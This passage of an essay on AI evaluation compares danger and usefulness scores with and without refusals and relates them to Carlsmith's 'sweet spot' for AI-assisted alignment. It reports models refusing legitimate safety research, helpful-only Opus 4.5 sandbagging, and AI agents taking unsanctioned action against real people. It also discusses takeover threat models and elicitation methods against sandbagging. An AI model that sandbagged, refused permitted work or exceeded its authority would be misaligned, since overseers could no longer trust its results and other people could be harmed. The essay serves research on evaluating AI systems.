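The last column is mostly empty because only o1 and o3-mini have research scores for both versions, and o3-mini's zeros are almost no evidence. The remaining evidence is the three-point gap on MLE-bench and o1-preview's identical scores on SWE-bench Verified, both from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024). The belief that research scores stay the same is therefore based on these two old comparisons and the reasonable expectation that models seldom refuse to debug code.

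Some cases don't fit the pattern. Opus 5 refused to help with influence campaigns, but it showed little ability to help with them even after its refusals were removed. Jailbreaks made Opus 4.6 slightly worse at questions it would have answered without them. Sonnet 4.5 would probably do more of the safety research if it stopped refusing, but Souly and colleagues didn't test a helpful-only version.

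Safety training can also change two models' results in opposite directions on the same test. In the con-artist game, it made o1 slightly more likely to get a payment. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that safety training made o3-mini less likely to get one, and that the version without it got paid in 79% of conversations.

### The ratio of danger to usefulness

People who want AI to help with alignment research often ask whether a model is useful enough to justify its danger. One simple way to compare the two is to divide one score by the other:

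**danger-to-usefulness ratio = score on a danger test ÷ score on a research test**

Suppose a model would score 50% on a danger test and 40% on a research test if it never refused. The released version refuses 92% of the danger requests and none of the research requests, so it scores 4% and 40%, a danger-to-research ratio of 0.1. A helpful-only version refuses only 2% of the danger requests, so it scores 49% and 40%, a ratio of about 1.2. Removing refusals has raised the ratio about twelvefold without changing the model's ability.

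The size of the jump in the ratio depends only on the refusal rates. The released version attempts 8% of the danger requests and the helpful-only version attempts 98%, which is 12.25 times as many. If the model's ability on the danger test were 5% instead of 50%, the ratio would still rise about twelvefold, from 0.01 to 0.12. A large jump is therefore evidence that the released version refuses a lot, not that the model is dangerous.

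Now suppose that better tools and more computing time raise both abilities by a quarter, to 62.5% and 50%.

| How the tester ran the invented tests | Danger | Research | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released version, ordinary tools | 4% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Refusals removed, ordinary tools | 49% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Released version, better tools | 5% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Refusals removed, better tools | 61% | 50% | 1.2 |
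| Danger with refusals removed and better tools, research with ordinary tools | 61% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Danger on the released version with ordinary tools, research with better tools | 4% | 50% | 0.08 |

General elicitation doesn't change the ratio in this example because it improves both abilities equally, but it could improve one more than the other. If the better tools raised research ability to 60%, the ratio without refusals would fall to about 1.0, reflecting a real change in what the model and its tools can do.

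Each of the last two rows compares the two tests under different conditions. The resulting ratios are 0.08 and 1.5, a nineteenfold difference for the same model. Someone could make the model look safe or dangerous by choosing which row to report, without saying anything false.

The same thing happens with real scores. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning setting, the setting Wallace and colleagues also used for their biology tests. If removing refusals left this score unchanged, the ratio of the danger score to the SWE-bench score would rise from 0 to 1.0 with the long-form questions on biological threats as the danger test, but fall from 0.42 to 0.36 with ProtocolQA. Running SWE-bench Verified at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model scored 47.9%, would raise the first ratio without refusals from 1.0 to 1.3.

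The ratio of a model's misuse score to its research score has no meaning on its own. Scores of 50% on a biology test and 50% on a programming test don't represent equal amounts of harm and benefit, and replacing either test with a harder one would change the ratio. At most, it can help compare models or versions on the same pair of tests under the same conditions. The ratio is undefined for o3-mini on OpenAI's own code changes, because the research score is zero.

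### Plans that rely on a sweet spot

These distortions matter most for plans that depend on a range of capability in which AI can do a great deal of alignment research but can't yet cause a catastrophe. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a range a sweet spot.

Carlsmith's argument starts from two feedback loops. In the first, AI systems help build more capable ones. In the second, people safely use AI to get better at making AI safe, judging how risky it is, and holding back its development when necessary. If AI speeds up only the first loop, Carlsmith expects that AI will soon become too capable to control, unless people greatly restrain its development. The plan is to make the second loop strong enough to outpace the first or slow it down.

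A model is in the sweet spot if it is capable enough to radically improve those three kinds of safety work, provided that people succeed in eliciting the work, and if the precautions people have taken leave it no way to disempower humanity. Better precautions can therefore widen the sweet spot, and AI can help build them.

If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith thinks the sweet spot is a good time to do it. If they paused earlier, they would have weaker AI to help them, and by a later pause they would be working beside systems that could take over. He doesn't think this argument is decisive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, through practice and new institutions, and people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to develop AI quickly until it is nearly too dangerous and then slow down.

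Carlsmith isn't sure that there will be a usable sweet spot. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it becomes useful enough. Progress might be so fast that the sweet spot is short, or people might fail to elicit the useful work. He mentions in a footnote that it could be hard to tell when AI has reached the sweet spot. Refusals are relevant to this last difficulty.

This example uses four invented models, each more capable than the last. A model is useful enough if it scores at least 50% on the research test, and too dangerous if it scores at least 50% on the danger test.

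| Model | Danger, refusals removed, good tools | Research, ordinary tools | Research, good tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 35% | 55% |
| C | 45% | 45% | 65% |
| D | 60% | 60% | 75% |

With good tools on both tests, B and C are useful enough without being too dangerous. But if the evaluator tests research ability with ordinary tools, D is the first model that appears useful enough, and it's already too dangerous, so it seems that no model meets both conditions.

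Measuring danger with refusals in place causes the opposite error. If the released version of D refuses 92% of the danger requests, it scores about 5%, so D seems to be in the sweet spot too. At that refusal rate, even a model with perfect ability would score only 8%, so greater ability would never move a model out of the sweet spot, and the test would never give anyone a reason to stop.

A company that wrongly thinks the sweet spot doesn't exist might give up on using AI for alignment research, a decision Carlsmith considers extremely foolish on current evidence. If a company instead wrongly assumes the sweet spot goes on forever, it might keep training more capable models until one of them could take over.

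### What Carlsmith's definition requires

Carlsmith's definition is a reason to measure both danger and usefulness without refusals and with plenty of effort. His condition for usefulness assumes successful elicitation, and he adds in a footnote that people must be willing to use a lot of computing power. His condition for danger concerns what AI systems could do, regardless of what they are inclined to do.

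He uses a separate term, the "spicy zone", for the stage when AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. A trained refusal is one way of choosing not to, so an evaluator who counts refusals as evidence that a model is still in the sweet spot may be testing a model in the spicy zone.

However, most of the danger tests in the table don't measure the danger Carlsmith is worried about, which is AI systems taking power for themselves. A biology test, for example, measures how much help a person could get with a weapon. An AI takeover would probably also require skills such as evading monitoring, getting hold of money and computers, and carrying out long plans without human help. Some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, would serve both a criminal and a rogue AI. But a model with its refusals removed could score highly on a biology test and still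 have no way to disempower anyone, so a twelvefold rise in the ratio on such a test wouldn't show that the sweet spot had closed.

A single range is also a simplification. In the comments under *AI for AI safety*, one reader accepted treating capability as a single quantity only in a toy model, and pointed out that developers differ in what they can safely build. Carlsmith replied that he had deliberately left out many complications, including the many dimensions of capability and the distinction between safety and elicitation. He also allows that each kind of safety work might have its own sweet spot. For example, AI might be good enough to help countries coordinate before it's good enough to do alignment research. An evaluator would then need several research tests, and a model might refuse some kinds of work much more than others.

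### Why evaluators test danger harder

Researchers have good reason to put more effort into measuring a model's danger than its usefulness. Those who overestimate its usefulness will find out when they try to use it and will mostly have wasted time, but those who underestimate its danger may find out only after an attack.

A developer can't take back weights that it has released or that someone has stolen. If a model has dangerous abilities, Bowen and colleagues advise having highly reliable safeguards in place before customers can fine-tune it, even on the developer's own servers. A developer can't follow that advice unless it knows what the model can do without its refusals.

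Usefulness may also need less special testing because companies already work hard to make models useful. Their engineers build research tools and train models to do research well, so ordinary effort on research ability may exceed special effort on biology.

These are strong arguments for using high estimates of danger when a company is deciding whether to release a model. They don't justify dividing a high estimate of danger by a low estimate of usefulness and treating the result as a fact about the model. An engineer who assumes the heaviest likely traffic and the weakest likely steel will design a safe bridge, but those assumptions would give a poor estimate of how much weight the bridge can hold.

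Caution about misuse also does harm if it makes AI look useless for safety work. For example, a mismatched comparison could make a model look too dangerous for its usefulness, leading alignment researchers to avoid it while capabilities researchers keep using it.

### Who holds the model

The right version to test depends on who would use the model, as it does when danger is scored on its own. For an ordinary customer of a closed model, the danger and usefulness scores should both come from the released version, and the danger test should include a serious attempt to jailbreak it. If the users have downloaded open weights, both scores should come from a version without refusals.

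Sometimes the benefit and the danger come from different versions of a model. A company's researchers might do all their work with the safety-trained version, while the main danger is that someone will steal the weights and remove the refusals. In that case, it makes sense to compare the danger of the model without refusals to the usefulness of the model with them, but only if the evaluator accounts for how likely the theft is.

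In the first invented example, the danger score was 4% with refusals and 49% without. If the chance of theft is 5%, the average danger score is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 49%, or about 6%. The ratio to a research score of 40% is then about 0.16, much closer to the released version's 0.1 than to the helpful-only version's 1.2. This average is crude, because harm doesn't rise in proportion to a test score, and the people able to steal a model's weights may be unusually capable of using them. One theft could easily matter more than a million refused requests. But to calculate the average, the evaluator has to state how likely theft is, whereas an evaluator who simply compares 49% with 40% is assuming that theft is certain.

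Refusals offer much less protection against a model that acts on its own aims, because they are mostly a response to user requests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters.

Nobody had asked the agents to target those people, so there was no such request to refuse. Some of the missing filters might still have helped, since a classifier can block attack code whether the idea came from the user or the model. For this kind of danger, evaluators have to measure a model's abilities and tendencies separately. A version without refusals is better for measuring abilities but poor for measuring tendencies, because helpful-only training can change them, as *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only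 Fine-tuning* found with sandbagging and misalignment. Evaluators should measure tendencies on the version people will use.

Refusals can also make tests for sabotage less informative. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage of safety research by Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Opus 4.5, but those models often refused the work, which left them no chance to sabotage it. The finding is therefore based on fewer opportunities for sabotage than there were scenarios.

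### A matched test

A fair comparison would require running both tests on both versions of the model, which gives four scores. The two versions should come from the same checkpoint, and the evaluator should say which external safeguards were on. A reader can then calculate the ratio with and without refusals and see whether the research score changed. No case in the table has all four scores for a modern model.

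The evaluator should also report refusals separately from failures. Each attempt could go into one of four groups: the model refused, claimed to have finished without really trying, tried and failed, or succeeded. The second group is important for agents, as Souly and colleagues showed in their tests.

Two teams could report very different refusal rates for the same behavior if they count refusals differently. Souly and colleagues' evaluator could rewind a conversation after a refusal and try a different approach. Suppose a model refuses the first time and complies the second time. Its refusal rate is 100% if any refusal counts, 0% if only the final branch counts, and 50% if the two branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues measured outcomes in all three ways.

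General elicitation should be equal on both tests: the same limits on computing power and time, the same number of attempts, tools of similar quality, and similar effort on prompts. If the evaluator reports the best of several snapshots on one test, it should do so on the other. If the model gets extra training in biology, it should also get extra training in research. gpt-oss got extra training in biology but not in research.

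OpenAI's early system cards show how easily the effort put into different tests can become unequal. o1 couldn't run code or edit files, so OpenAI tested it on SWE-bench Verified with a public scaffold and gave it five tries to produce a fix, while models on the DNA-ordering task had Ranger's browser harness. Both setups were sensible for their tasks, but nobody had designed them to be equal. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI warned that its results for biology, hacking, persuasion and AI research were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. A comparison of two lower bounds is reliable only if both understate the models' abilities by about the same amount.

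Equal effort is hard to define exactly, partly because the developer has already spent years making the model good at programming. Evaluators can work around this by reporting scores at several levels of effort, such as one attempt with simple tools, ten attempts with good tools, and extra training. Readers could then compare the two tests at whichever level they think is realistic and see whether either score was still rising when the evaluator stopped.

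Evaluators also need to check the version without refusals. Bowen and colleagues argue that such a model should, at a minimum, comply with every request it's capable of fulfilling and do at least as well as the ordinary version on uncontroversial tasks. They criticize Meta's cybersecurity tests of models "without guardrails", in which the models still persistently refused requests. An evaluator could show whether a helpful-only model meets both conditions by publishing its refusal rate and both versions' scores on some harmless tasks. If the helpful-only version did worse on those tasks, removing refusals probably damaged the model, and its danger and research scores would both be too low.

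Research tests should include sensitive safety tasks, such as building a model that deceives its auditors, and score them separately. In a single average, refusals on these few tasks could look like noise, even if the model were useless for half of the work that some alignment researchers do.

Detecting small effects also requires large tests. To reliably detect a difference between 24% and 27%, the gap between o1's two versions on MLE-bench, an evaluator would need roughly 3,300 tasks for each version if the results were independent. MLE-bench has 75. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Repeating each task many times also reduces it. Even so, an evaluator with 75 tasks can rule out only a large effect. That is enough for most purposes, because whether refusals lower a model's research score by one point or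 three matters little if they lower its biology score by 50.

An easier first step is to count refusals in research tests that developers have already run. If there are almost none, a smaller test could answer the remaining question of whether helpful-only training changed the model's ability.

### When elicitation sets an upper limit

A matched test shows how danger compares with usefulness, but it doesn't guarantee that either score is close to the most the model could do. To provide that guarantee, Redwood Research says, a capability evaluation should produce an upper limit on how harmful a model could be in a particular setting. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a similar but more manageable task, gets the best performance they can on it, and uses the result to estimate the limit.

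Redwood distinguishes between two purposes of elicitation, one of which is to match what a human attacker could get out of the model. This works if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled.

A comparison can put equal effort into both tests and still understate the danger. If testers spend a week improving the tools for each test, but a well-funded group would spend a year on the weapon, the danger score is too low. The evaluator should therefore base the level of effort on the most capable attacker it is worried about, then raise the effort on the research test to match.

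The other purpose is to find out how a model might behave by itself in real use, including any use of abilities it might hide during a test. Redwood argues that prompting a helpful-only model is enough if its training has removed most causes of underperformance and the remaining ones are unlikely. The possible causes Redwood lists include sandbagging, leftover aversion to harm, and imitation, in which the model does what a person would do even though it could do better with its own strategy.

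Selective sandbagging is harder to rule out. Redwood thought models at the time weren't capable of it, so prompting a helpful-only model would be good enough. That assumption is weaker now that helpful-only Opus 4.5 has sandbagged on arithmetic, although Anthropic's checks found nothing similar in the real danger tests.

Redwood's solution is to train the model on some of the dangerous tasks and test it on others. If a model that sandbags on the test tasks would also sandbag on the training tasks, and training penalizes this, its test score should rise towards its true ability. Researchers can test this method by training a model to underperform and checking whether they can recover the hidden ability. However, a model that learned to sandbag by itself might respond differently to the training.

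A matched test should include this training step for both danger and research, since Redwood points out that the same ideas apply to getting safety work out of powerful AI agents. But the same training may not work equally well for both. Redwood notes that a model that sandbagged on research in general would have to withstand many engineers trying to make it better at research. A model that sandbagged only on a few weapons tests would face much less pressure.

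Alignment research may be an exception. Training can penalize poor work only if the graders can recognize it. They can easily tell whether code passes its tests, but not whether a new explanation of why models deceive people is the best one the model could have produced. After equal training on both tests, a model could still score well below its ability in alignment research. Carlsmith treats this as one of the most serious objections to relying on AI for safety work, along with the possibility that AI systems would sabotage that work in particular.

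Redwood's argument also applies only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. The developer of a closed model can repeat both tests whenever better tools appear. But no team of testers can try everything the research community might later do with open weights, so even a well-matched comparison of an open model's danger and usefulness will go out of date on both measures.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs an upper limit on its danger, while someone planning to rely on AI for alignment research needs a lower limit on its usefulness, because the plan fails if the model doesn't help. Combining the two limits is a legitimate way to test whether there is a sweet spot even on pessimistic assumptions. If a sweet spot appears in the matched test but not in the pessimistic one, the most useful response may be to get better at eliciting alignment research, since that would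 raise the lower limit without making the model better at building weapons.
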